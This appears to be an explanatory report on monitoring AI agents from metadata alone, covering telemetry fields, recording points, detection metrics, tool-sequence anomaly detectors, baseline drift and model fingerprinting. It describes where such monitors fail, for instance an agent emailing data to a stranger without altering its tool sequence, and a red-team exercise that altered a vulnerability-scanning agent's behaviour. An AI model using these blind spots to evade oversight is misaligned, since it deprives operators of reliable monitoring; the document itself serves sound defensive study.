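# Monitoring AI agents from metadata: what tool-call order, latency and completion signals show without reading content

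## What is metadata about an AI agent, and who can record it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model sends it a request, and the model replies either with text for the user or with a tool call, which names a program outside the model and supplies its arguments. The software runs that program, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when a person or a preset limit stops it. A run is everything from the first request to the end of the loop. Companies let agents edit code, query databases and send messages, and they keep records of the runs, as they do for other software, to find faults, control costs and catch misuse.

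These records hold two kinds of information. Content is the text or data in prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results. Metadata is everything else recorded about the run, such as which tools the agent called and in what order, how long each call took, how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the agent used, which steps returned errors and how the run ended. A monitor is a system that observes runs and scores or flags them. A monitor restricted to metadata works from something like an itemised phone bill, which lists the numbers, times and durations of calls but not the conversations.

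### One run, recorded twice

Suppose a programmer at a small company types this request: "The March invoices show the wrong tax. Find the bug, fix it, and email Dana when the tests pass." The agent makes five tool calls and then replies, "I fixed the tax rate, the tests pass, and I have emailed Dana." The run and all its figures are invented, but the fields are typical. With content, the trace (the structured record of the run) looks like this:

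| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file | billing/tax.py | The program text, with a tax rate of 0.19 |
| 2 | search | TAX_RATE | Three matches in two files |
| 3 | edit_file | billing/tax.py, replace 0.19 with 0.21 | Edit applied |
| 4 | run_tests | tests/billing | A test report that ends "42 passed" |
| 5 | send_email | To Dana: "The March tax is fixed. Please reissue the invoices." | Message accepted |

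Without content, the same five calls leave this:

| Step | Start (s) | Tool | Duration (ms) | Input (bytes) | Result (bytes) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | read_file | 12 | 25 | 4,210 | ok |
| 2 | 4.8 | search | 85 | 20 | 240 | ok |
| 3 | 9.6 | edit_file | 15 | 51 | 12 | ok |
| 4 | 12.3 | run_tests | 8,400 | 24 | 1,150 | ok |
| 5 | 24.0 | send_email | 640 | 75 | 16 | ok |

The trace also includes six model calls, one before each tool call and one for the closing reply, each with a duration and token counts. A header gives the request's length (96 characters), the reply's length (62 characters) and a final status of "completed" after 26.5 seconds.

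Someone who has only the second table can tell that this was programming work, that the tests ran after the edit, and that a message went out after the tests. They can't tell whether 0.21 is the right tax rate or who received the email. If the agent had sent a customer list to a stranger, the fifth row might have differed only in its byte count. "Ok" means only that the tool returned without an error. A test may still have failed, because some test tools report a failing test as an error and others return it as an ordinary result. "Completed" is a declared completion, which means that the software reported the task as done and no one has checked it.

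### Where the line falls

The definitions above count tool names as metadata and tool arguments as content. A more general rule fits most fields. Metadata consists of numbers, times, random identifiers and values from a list that the software's makers fixed before the run, while content consists of words or data that a user, a model or a tool supplied during it. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, is a good test of this rule because it lists which fields the program exports by default and which need an extra setting.

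Claude Code's event log records the names of built-in tools, but not of tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside programs. It labels all of those "mcp_tool". A name that someone at the company made up can reveal a client or a project, which is a reason to hide it, but hiding it also removes information a monitor may need. If the company in the example had connected its own email tool, step 5 would appear as "mcp_tool", and so would a harmless calendar lookup through MCP.

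A file path is an argument, and Claude Code withholds it by default. But its events can include the workspace directories that the user selected in the desktop app, so a folder named after a client may still appear in the log. For shell commands, traces omit the full command line but include the first program in it if that program is on a fixed list (git or npm, for example). Otherwise, they record only "other".

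Hashed values are harder to classify. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and the same text always produces the same string. Claude Code hashes plugin names so that an administrator can count distinct plugins without recording their names. This hides a value only if nobody can guess it. Anyone who knows the hash function can hash every plugin name in a public catalogue and look for matches, and the same attack works on email addresses and common file paths. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this attack by anyone who doesn't hold the key, but the key holder can still carry it out. A hashed argument therefore counts as content if its values can be guessed.

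Response length counts as metadata because it is a number, but it reveals the answer when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Error reports can be separated more cleanly into metadata and content. When a tool fails, Claude Code always exports a category such as "Error:ENOENT", the standard code for a missing file, but withholds the full message, which may quote the path. When a request to the model fails, however, it exports the error message without any extra setting.

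The user's stated goal is content, since it is part of the prompt. This case matters more than the others because, without the goal, a monitor cannot check whether the agent did what the user wanted, only whether the run resembles other runs. A goal chosen from a fixed menu would count as metadata under the rule. Claude Code exports the names of its built-in commands, but it replaces the names users gave to their own workflows with "custom".

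When the model refuses a request, the reason may come from a list of four categories that includes "cyber" and "bio". Anthropic withholds this value by default even though it isn't free text, presumably because the word "bio" next to an employee's email address is damaging by itself.

### What the software records by default

Many products take their field names from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software emits about its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assign each field a requirement level. An error's class is required if the operation failed. Tool names and token counts are "recommended". Prompts, responses, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results are "opt-in", and software that follows the conventions "SHOULD NOT capture them by default". Developers who want content can attach it to the trace, an option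 described in the conventions as best suited to settings such as pre-production testing. They can also store it elsewhere under separate access controls and leave only a reference in the trace.

These conventions have the status "Development", so their fields may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions have since moved to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says content capture is still opt-in under the current version.

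Claude Code follows the same policy. It exports nothing to a company's own systems until someone switches telemetry on, and then it records the length of each prompt and response but not the text. Separate settings add prompt text, response text, tool call details, full tool inputs and outputs, and the raw requests and responses between the program and the model. Even the raw record leaves out Claude's extended thinking, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

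The default record is quite detailed even without content. For each finished tool call, it includes the duration, the outcome, and the size of the input and result in bytes. Claude Code's optional traces also separate the time a tool spent running from the time it spent waiting for the user's permission. Without that separation, a user who was slow to respond would look like a slow tool. Two properties of the record can mislead anyone who studies the order of calls. First, events are numbered per process rather than per session, so a resumed session can repeat numbers, and Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first. Second, a call that the user rejects produces a decision event but no result event, so a monitor that reads only results will miss rejected calls.

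Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, now states that events contain only metadata unless an administrator enables prompts and tool details. An earlier version of the page stated that events always included both. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes the older arrangement at Elastic, a search and security software company whose security team collected events from Claude Code and Cowork through the same pipeline. Claude Code redacted prompts and tool arguments unless someone enabled them, while Cowork included full details automatically. The two products emitted the same five types of event, but only Cowork's default settings let an employer read what its staff had typed. Anyone who interprets such a log needs to know which version and settings produced it.

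By default, Cowork attaches the user's email address and the selected workspace directories to every event, and Claude Code attaches the email address whenever it has one, so neither product's records are anonymous. Anthropic leaves detection to the customer, whose own systems have to establish what is normal from Claude Code's raw events and raise alerts.

### Four places to record a run

The telemetry described so far comes from the agent's own software. Other parties can record the same run, and what they can learn depends on which part of the agent's loop they observe.

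| Recording point | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, responses, requested tool calls, the results that go back to the model, token counts, request times | Anything a tool did beyond the result it returned; runs on another provider's model |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Name, arguments, result and duration of every call that passes through it | The user's prompt, the model's replies, tools built into the agent |
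| User's machine | The agent's own trace, running processes, connections, configuration files | Agents that run in the cloud |
| Network | Addresses, times and sizes of encrypted packets | Tool names, the process behind a connection, models that run locally |

The provider has to process the content to run the model, so monitoring only metadata is a choice about what to store and inspect. Its timings are less exact than those recorded on the machine. In the example run, the provider would see the 8.4 seconds of testing only as part of a longer gap between one response and the next request, which would also include any wait for the user's permission.

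A gateway in front of the tools can time each call directly, but only if the call is routed through it. In the example, it might record the email and miss the file edit. Companies also place gateways between the agent and the model. These can log much the same exchanges as the provider. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, list several such products and point out that most agents can switch routes through a single configuration variable, so the route is an unreliable sign of what is running.

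Canale and Soulis study agents that an employee has installed on the user's machine without the company's approval. Nobody has set such an agent up to report to the company, so the evidence has to come from the operating system. They argue that behaviour typical of an agent, such as holding a connection to a remote service while running commands, cannot alone identify one, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. An ordinary software installer also keeps a connection open and runs commands. Telling the two apart requires knowing the identity of the remote service and of the software, which cannot be learned from the structure of processes and connections, however detailed the record.

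The paper's own tool, Agent Detector, therefore combines behaviour with identity. Once an hour it checks which processes on a Windows computer are connected to known language-model services and whether those processes also run command shells. It also checks which configuration files and installed programs are present and which programs Windows has recorded as having run, but it reads no content. The test used one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and was repeated five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every behavioural twin, whereas Agent Detector flagged none of them and detected every agent in most runs.

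The bench is too small to rank detectors, by its authors' own account, but the misses show some of the detector's limits. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated services, so the detector can identify them only while the computer's cache of recent name lookups still holds the entry, which is one to five minutes. An agent that ran intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. The rule for a probable agent also requires a command shell, so it misses an agent that edits files or sends web requests from inside its own process without starting one. In the example run, perhaps only the test step would have triggered the rule. Agent Detector can detect whether an agent is present, which comes before most of the questions in this report, but it cannot judge whether the agent did its job.

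An observer on the network has the least information. According to Canale and Soulis, this observer sees an encrypted connection, often to an address shared with unrelated services, but not which process opened it. The observer also cannot see laptops outside the company network. Packet sizes and times still allow some inference, as the later discussion of privacy explains.

### Why leave the content out

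For the network observer encryption settles the matter. Everyone else has to choose, and confidentiality is usually the first reason to leave content out. An agent's content includes whatever it read along the way: source code, customer records, sometimes passwords. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and it gives three grounds against recording them by default: the cost of storage, regulation, and the need to give the engineers who run a system different access from those who may see its users' data. A contract can have the same effect. A provider that has promised a customer not to retain prompts cannot go back and read them when a run turns out to have gone wrong, though it may still have the metadata if the contract allows that. (Some laws push the other way and require logs.)

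The cost of logging raw requests is easy to underestimate, because an agent sends its history to the model again with every call. In the example run, the agent reads a file of 4,210 bytes at step 1, and each of the five later requests includes the text of that file. A log of the raw requests would therefore store 21,050 bytes for that one read, and a longer run would repeat the text more times. Reading the log costs more than storing it, whether the reader is a person or another language model, and that cost grows with the amount of text. The metadata row for the file read stays about the same size however large the file is.

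These points explain why people would like metadata to be enough, but they don't show that it is. That depends on how often a monitor gets the answer right without reading content.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Most monitors in the research literature give each run a score and flag those above a cut-off. To measure how well a monitor works, researchers need to know which runs were actually bad. A run's final status is not enough to tell them, because an agent can finish its task normally and still deliver a wrong answer (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on AgentOps*). Researchers therefore have to label runs by verified outcome, meaning a result checked independently of the agent.

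Suppose such a check finds 10 bad runs among 100, and a monitor flags 17 of the 100:

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, 8 out of 17, or about 47%. These three measures are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. More than half of this monitor's alarms are false, even though it flags most of the bad runs and only 10% of the good ones. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad, and it falls when bad runs are rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

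All three figures change with the cut-off, so researchers often report AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random good one. The 100 runs form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the bad run has the higher score in 810 of them, AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1.0. The table shows only how many good and bad runs fell on each side of one cut-off, not how the runs were ordered within each side, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. An operator also cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.90 alone how many false alarms to expect.

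## How does a detector score the order of tool calls?

Detectors for AI agents judge the order of tool calls using an idea from security research in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to notice new kinds of break-in, so they looked for departures from a program's normal behaviour rather than for known attacks. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) did this with system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They recorded the name and position of each call and ignored its arguments and timing.

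### Short sequences of system calls

The method starts with a database of normal behaviour. For every call, the database lists which calls have followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to k places. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with k = 3 and one normal run:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit. After this run, the entry for "open" lists the calls that followed it: read and getrlimit one place later, mmap two places later, and mmap and close three places later.

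If a new run differs only in having open instead of mmap as its fourth call, it contains four pairs that are not in the database: open directly after open, open two places after read, getrlimit two places after open, and open three places after open. A run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here L is 8 and k is 3, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the new run's score is 4/18, or 22%.

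The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix machines. Forrest and colleagues composed 112 messages to cover as many normal situations as they could, including very long messages, forwarding and bounced mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six calls, only about 1,500 database entries, which was much less variation than the researchers had expected. Sendmail's database lacked 4.8% of the sequences from a web server and 32.1% of those from a detailed directory listing. The method also detected several common intrusions through sendmail and the printing program lpr. A later paper, *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997), applied machine learning to both normal and abnormal runs. In preliminary experiments, this approach separated every abnormal sendmail run in the test traces from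 the normal ones.

Agents are harder to monitor this way because a model can request any of its tools at any point, while sendmail's code limits the sequences it can produce. Agent runs are also shorter. Sendmail made an average of more than 13,000 system calls per test message, while the coding agents studied in *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) averaged between 13 and 65 steps per run. A run of five calls has only nine pairs when k = 3, so one harmless substitution can raise its score from 0 to 44%.

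### Rules written in advance

With the simplest detector for agents, a person writes down which sequences of tool calls are acceptable, so it needs no record of normal runs. For instance, a company might require an agent to run the tests after its last edit and before it sends any email.

Oderinwale's software library, ProcGrep, lets developers write rules like this in a configuration file and score runs against them. One example awards 0.10 points for at least two searches or file reads before the first edit, 0.15 for making an edit, 0.25 for a test within five steps of an edit, and 0.10 for submitting the work. It adds 0.10 if a test came before the first edit, and subtracts 0.15 for five edits in a row and 0.05 for an edit with no search or read before it. The invoice run in the previous section, in which the agent read a file, searched, edited, tested and sent an email, would earn 0.50,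 missing only the points for an early test and for submitting the work.

A rule is quick to check, and the person who receives the alarm can see exactly what triggered it. But a rule measures whether the agent followed a procedure, not whether it did the job well. Oderinwale scored nine agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Claude 4 solved the most, 59%, but came eighth on the rule score with 0.345. The top rule score, 0.600, went to Claude 3.5 running in Agentless, which solved 41%. Agentless is a harness (the software around the model) that takes the model through a fixed series of steps, so it was bound to do well on rules that reward those steps. Oderinwale describes the point values as "relatively arbitrary".

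ProcGrep also scored a perfect 1.000 at finding runs that match a described pattern, while the best language model scored 0.278. This shows that language models are unreliable at this task, but it doesn't show that the rules pick out the right runs, because Oderinwale counted the structural search's results as the correct answers.

### Transition probabilities

A detector can also learn what is normal by counting which tools followed each tool in past good runs and converting the counts into probabilities. It then scores a new run by how surprising its transitions are. A transition with probability P scores −log₂ P bits, so a step that follows half the time scores 1 bit, and one that follows a quarter of the time scores 2.

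Suppose the probability of an edit after a read is 0.5, of a test after an edit 0.5, and of an edit after a test 0.25. An agent that reads a file, edits it, tests it, edits again and tests again gets this score:

| Transition | Probability | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| read → edit | 0.5 | 1 |
| edit → test | 0.5 | 1 |
| test → edit | 0.25 | 2 |
| edit → test | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 |

If an email follows a read only 1% of the time, the single transition in a run that consists of a read and then an email has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, more than the other run's four transitions combined.

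The total is a poor score for comparing runs because it grows with their length. An agent that needs ten rounds of editing and testing after its first test reaches 32 bits without doing anything strange. Dividing by the number of transitions removes this effect but hides rare steps. If 99 transitions in a run of 100 average 1.25 bits, as in the table, and the other is an email sent straight after a read, the whole run averages 1.30 bits. The run with ten extra rounds of editing and testing averages 1.45, so the detector would rank it as more suspicious than the run with the unusual email.

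Scoring a run by its least likely transition would prevent this, since 6.6 bits stands out against a maximum of 2. But longer runs are more likely to include a rare step. If good agents send an email after 1% of their reads, independently each time, a good run with 50 reads has about a 40% chance of including at least one such email. Averaging over a short moving window reduces both problems but doesn't remove either.

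A transition that never occurred in the past runs has an estimated probability of zero and therefore an infinite score, so a single harmless new step would outweigh everything else in the run. Detectors usually avoid this by smoothing, which gives every possible transition a small probability. The simplest version adds one to each count. If the record contains 200 transitions out of "read" and there are ten possible next tools, a tool that never followed a read gets a probability of 1/210 and scores 7.7 bits. With only 20 recorded transitions, it would get 1/30 and score 4.9 bits. The score of a new step therefore depends on how much data the detector has, and novelty should count as weak evidence when there is little data.

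Scoring pairs also ignores everything before the previous call. An agent could read a confidential file, make a trivial edit, run the tests and send an email, and each step might be common after the one before it. A detector could condition on the previous two or three calls instead, but twenty tools form 400 possible pairs, 8,000 triples and 160,000 sequences of four. With a few dozen calls per run, most of the longer sequences would never appear in the record, and the detector would depend on smoothing for nearly all its scores.

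A rare step also stands out more when the agent is normally predictable. Oderinwale trained a predictor of the agent's next action. With Claude 3.5 as the model in both cases, the predictor was right 82% of the time for Agentless but only 50% for SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model choose the order of its actions. Ordinary SWE-agent runs contain many mildly unexpected steps, which makes an unusual one harder to pick out.

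Better probability estimates wouldn't help the detector catch a wrong argument, because it scores only the order of the tool calls. If the agent in the invoice run had emailed a stranger instead of Dana, the run would have received the same score.

### Templates of normal runs

A third approach stores acceptable sequences as templates and checks whether a new run fits them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns its templates from the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools. One of the test agents directs patients to the right clinic department. It calls tool A1 to look up symptom keywords, tool A2 to analyse the patient's description, and then one tool for each suitable department.

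A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics (B) and psychiatry (M), and the agent may call those two tools in either order. TraceAegis infers from past runs that B and M are on the same level, below A2, which is below A1. It then divides each run into units that descend one level at a time, so A1→A2→B→M and A1→A2→M→B both produce the units A1→A2→B and A1→A2→M. A detector that stored whole runs would need an example of each order before it accepted both.

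TraceAegis divides each new run in the same way and flags it if any unit is new. This check would catch an agent that called B before A1, but not one that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, because A1→A2→C is a normal sequence for other patients. TraceAegis therefore has a second check, which reads content. A language model summarises the inputs and outputs of past runs into rules, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics", and TraceAegis compares the new run's inputs and outputs with these rules.

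Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had a tool-call sequence not seen in normal use, and the other half had a normal sequence but something wrong in the request or the tool responses. When TraceAegis used DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it was 0.814 and 0.739. These scores come from the paper's results table, because its introduction assigns the best scores to the wrong agents.

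The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about half of the test runs were bad, which is an unusually high share. On the clinic agent, the DeepSeek version found 96% of the bad runs and falsely flagged about 3% of the good ones. At those rates, if only one run in a hundred were bad, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the order of calls. Liu and colleagues switched off the content rules and still measured a recall of about 92%. But half of the abnormal runs had familiar sequences, so a detector using only order should have had a recall of at most about 50%. Either the reduced version still read content, or the "familiar" runs differed from normal ones in some other way. The second explanation is possible, since those runs averaged 6.63 calls in the clinic test, against 4.67 for normal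 runs. Either way, an operator can't infer from the 92% how well a detector would work with only tool names and their order.

In a separate exercise at a technology company, an internal team altered the behaviour of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences. One attack made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, which is visible in the order of its tool calls. Another replaced a normal web address with a script that opened an outside connection. This didn't change the order, so detecting it required reading the content.

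### Distance from normal runs

The methods described so far work on sequences. A detector can instead reduce each run to a list of numbers, such as how many calls it made, what share went to each tool and how much it cost, and then measure how far that list is from the lists for normal runs.

The distance has to take account of numbers that normally rise and fall together. Suppose normal runs average 20 tool calls with a standard deviation of 5, and cost an average of $0.40 with a standard deviation of $0.10, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. Two new runs each make 25 calls, but the first costs $0.50 and the second costs $0.30. Every number is one standard deviation from its average, but extra calls usually cost extra money, so the first run is ordinary and the second is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance captures this difference. For two numbers with standardised values a and b and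 correlation r, its square is (a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²). The squared distance is about 1.1 for the first run and 20 for the second.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a related calculation to test whether an agent's behaviour has changed after an update. It turns each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers and compares the average fingerprint of old runs with that of new ones, using Hotelling's T², a statistical test based on the Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. The numbers come from six families: the share of calls to each tool, the structure of the run, the form of the final output, the mix of action types, errors and recoveries, and cost. Bhardwaj does not list the 14 numbers individually.

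This fingerprint contains little information about order. An agent that tested before editing would have the same tool shares as one that tested afterwards. The fingerprint also uses some content, although AgentAssay's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes fingerprints as representing what the agent did "rather than what it said". The error flags come from the output of each step, but a monitor could get many of them from status codes instead. The readability score in the output family can only be computed from the text of the final answer.

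AgentAssay's main result is a "power" of 86% for detecting changes with fingerprints, compared with 0% for tests that only record whether each run passed. Power normally means the share of real changes that a test detects. But every model in this experiment passed every task, and Bhardwaj had not yet tried deliberately making an agent worse. Without a known change to detect, there is no way to tell whether the 86% reflects real detections or false alarms. One of the paper's charts also shows the figure as 79%. The experiment shows that fingerprints vary in ways that pass rates don't, but it doesn't establish that a monitor could use the variation to detect a problem.

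### Setting a threshold without bad runs

A score produces an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. Forrest and colleagues reported their mismatch scores without choosing a threshold, though they noted that a working system would need one. Operators usually have many good runs and few confirmed bad ones, so they often have to set the threshold from good runs alone.

To set the alarm threshold, the operator divides the good runs into two groups, builds the baseline from one and scores the other, because a detector gives artificially low scores to runs it has already learned from. For example, the messages that Forrest and colleagues used to build sendmail's database had no mismatches when scored against it. If the operator holds back 99 good runs and sets the threshold at their highest score, a new good run is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Its chance of exceeding the threshold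 is therefore 1%, whichever scoring method the detector uses. Even that rate can be a burden, since a company with 5,000 runs a day would get 50 false alarms. A rate of 0.1% would require 999 held-back runs.

This procedure controls false alarms but leaves recall unknown, because the calculation uses no bad runs. Bad runs, like good ones, may rarely cross the threshold.

The good runs must also be free of attacks, because an undetected attack among them may have a high score that becomes the threshold. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by running a program through as many normal uses as possible and by tracing its actual use. Artificial runs are easier to keep free of attacks, but they include only the situations that someone thought to test. Live runs show how people actually use the program, which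 can include misuse.

### Why a new model, prompt or tool invalidates the baseline

The 1% guarantee holds only while new runs come from the same agent doing the same kinds of work. Forrest and colleagues made each database specific to one software version, configuration and pattern of use. They reran their standard messages for each variant of the operating system and of sendmail's settings.

Agents change more often than sendmail did, and the changes can be larger. If a developer renames "read_file" to "open_file", every transition into and out of that tool becomes new, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. A new tool has no history. A sentence added to the prompt, such as an instruction to run the tests twice, makes a rare transition common.

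A new model can greatly change the length of an agent's runs and the order of its tool calls. In Oderinwale's data, replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 4 in the same harness raised the average run from 33 to 65 steps. With Claude 4, 60% of all transitions were from one file read to another. A monitor with a Claude 3.5 baseline would have raised alarms on the Claude 4 agent, even though it was the better agent.

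Oderinwale also measured how much the mix of actions differs between agents, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is 0 when two agents use each action in the same proportion and 1 when they have no actions in common. Two generations of the same model family differed by 0.518, and the same model in two harnesses by 0.533. Changing the software around a model can therefore alter its behaviour as much as changing the model. But the harness comparison is probably an extreme case, because it appears to be based on Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent and in Agentless, which sets the steps for the model.

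The safest response is to keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent. One example is agentnorm, a small package on PyPI. In its sample output, a run has a volume score of 7.31 against a threshold of 3.02, but the message also includes "cold start: no history for this agent version", so the operator knows the comparison may be meaningless. A company can shorten the cold start by running a fixed set of tasks on the new version before release, as the sendmail researchers did with their messages.

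Updating one baseline continuously is more convenient, but it lets gradual changes become normal without anyone approving them. TraceAegis has a similar problem because new runs can add relationships between tools to its templates but cannot remove old ones. A sequence that was normal for last year's agent therefore remains acceptable for this year's unless someone rebuilds the templates.

A provider can update a model, or serve a different one, under the same name without the operator knowing. The operator would then see a sudden rise in alarms and might look for an attack.

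### Recognising an agent by its working style

If agents have recognisable habits, a monitor could detect such a substitution and warn that the baseline no longer applies. Several studies have tested how well an agent's actions identify it.

Oderinwale trained a classifier to identify which of nine agents had produced a run from its pattern of actions. On runs it had not seen, the classifier was right 85.7% of the time (rounded up to "near 90%" in the paper's conclusion), compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy barely changed on tasks that were absent from the training data, so the classifier was recognising the agents' habits rather than particular bugs. For example, DeepSeek-R1 in a harness called DARS created a file directly after a search at 32 times the comparison rate.

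The nine agents differed in both harness and model, though, and the classifier identified harnesses with fixed steps almost perfectly. The overall figure therefore overstates how well it could distinguish two models in the same harness, which an operator would need to do to notice that one model had been replaced with another. The two agents it confused most often, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both ran in SWE-agent.

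Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, kept the harness fixed and tried to identify the model. Their system, LIDAR, gives the agent three small coding tasks, each in two versions. In one pair, the second version makes the first test run fail with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent retries at once, investigates or changes the code. It converts the six runs into 272 numbers and compares them with reference runs from each known model, using a form of the Mahalanobis distance. LIDAR identified the correct model out of 24 in 91.4% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the harness, compared with about 4% for guessing.

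Identifying a model is harder when it may be one that LIDAR has no references for. Wang and colleagues tested this with 16 known models and four unknown ones. LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of the samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from unknown models. An operator who suspects an unannounced substitution faces this harder problem, because the replacement could be any model. LIDAR also sets the tasks. A monitor that only watches customers' runs would have to distinguish differences between models from differences between tasks, which this experiment doesn't test.

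Models from different companies can also use tools in similar ways. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) represented the tool use of 18 models as graphs and compared these with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Pairs of models from the same family were only 5.9 percentage points more alike than pairs from different families. On two of the measures, Kimi-K2, a model from another company, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. One reason may be distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. In Oderinwale's data, the most similar pair of agents was a distilled model and its teacher, with a divergence of 0.25.

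For a monitor restricted to metadata, the main difficulty is that all these systems use some content:

| System | Available from metadata | Requires content |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Tool names and their order | Tool inputs and outputs, for the second check |
| ProcGrep | The order and frequency of actions, once each has a label | Some of the labels, which come from the agent's code changes |
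| LIDAR | Counts and order of tool calls, whether a call succeeded | 58 of the 272 numbers, which describe what the agent wrote; action labels, which depend on tool arguments and results; checks of the finished code |
| AgentAssay | Tool shares, run length, cost, output length | The readability score; error flags, where there is no status code |

Many coding agents do most of their work through a single shell tool, which can read a file, change it or run a test. The log would show the same tool name for all three actions, so someone has to read the command to label each one. The program names that Claude Code records for some commands would supply only part of the labels.

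Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring how well identification works without content. They estimated that the organisation of a run, such as the order of its actions, accounted for about 28% of the evidence behind LIDAR's identifications, and that command use, task decisions and the agent's visible writing also contributed. But even the order in that estimate is an order of labelled actions, so the 28% doesn't measure the contribution of metadata. None of the experiments removed whole feature families based on whether they came from content, and nobody has yet measured how accurately agents can be identified from tool names, order and status codes alone.

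## What do latency, duration and token counts reveal?

The detectors described so far use the order of an agent's tool calls or totals such as run length and cost. A trace also records when each step started and ended. These times are easy to collect, but the same duration can have many causes. An agent that takes five minutes may have worked the whole time, or it may have spent four minutes waiting for someone to approve an action.

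### Two five-minute runs

If an agent does one thing at a time, the duration of its run is the sum of five parts. The two runs in this table are invented:

| Part | What happens | Run A (s) | Run B (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | A request waits until one of the provider's servers is free | 3 | 32 |
| Reading the prompt | The model processes its input | 7 | 8 |
| Generating tokens | The model writes its output | 50 | 20 |
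| Running tools | Programs outside the model do their work | 235 | 10 |
| Waiting for approval | The user decides whether to allow a tool call | 5 | 230 |
| Total | | 300 | 300 |

Suppose run A was slow because of its tools, perhaps a long set of tests, and run B was slow because its user took a long time to approve a tool call. Someone reading a log with only the start and end of each run can't tell which delay occurred. Adding the start and end of every call may not help, because if the log counts the wait for approval as part of the tool call, both runs show 60 seconds of model calls and 240 seconds of tool calls.

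Three more timestamps for each step separate the runs completely. The time of the user's decision splits the 240 seconds into waiting for the user and tool execution, as Claude Code's optional traces do. The arrival of the first token splits the 60 seconds of model calls into 10 seconds before output and 50 seconds of output in run A, and into 40 and 20 in run B. The time when a server starts on the request separates queueing from reading. Usually only the provider knows that time, so everyone else has to treat queueing, reading and network travel as a single delay before the first token.

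When an agent does several things at once, their durations add up to more than the elapsed time. Two one-minute tests that run side by side add up to two minutes of tool time but finish in one minute. A monitor that stores durations without start times would overestimate how long the agent was busy.

### What each part shows

An observer can estimate the length of a model's output from its generation time. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time because each token depends on the previous ones. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) treats the time per output token as roughly constant, so generation time grows in proportion to output length. At 20 milliseconds per token, run A's 50 seconds correspond to about 2,500 tokens and run B's 20 seconds to about 1,000.

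Zhang and colleagues tested how well an outsider could use this relationship in applications that ask a model to classify a text and explain its choice. In these applications, explanations for one class tend to be longer than those for another. The researchers inferred GPT-4o's chosen class with a success rate of 86.9% from exact token counts and 74.7% from only the response times measured over the internet, which indicate length less precisely.

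An operator rarely needs to estimate the token count because the log already contains it. Dividing that count by the generation time gives the model's speed, which is more useful. A lasting change in speed suggests that the provider has changed the model or its serving setup. Neither number gives the length of the visible answer, because providers generally count hidden reasoning as output. An agent can generate 2,500 tokens and then reply with one sentence.

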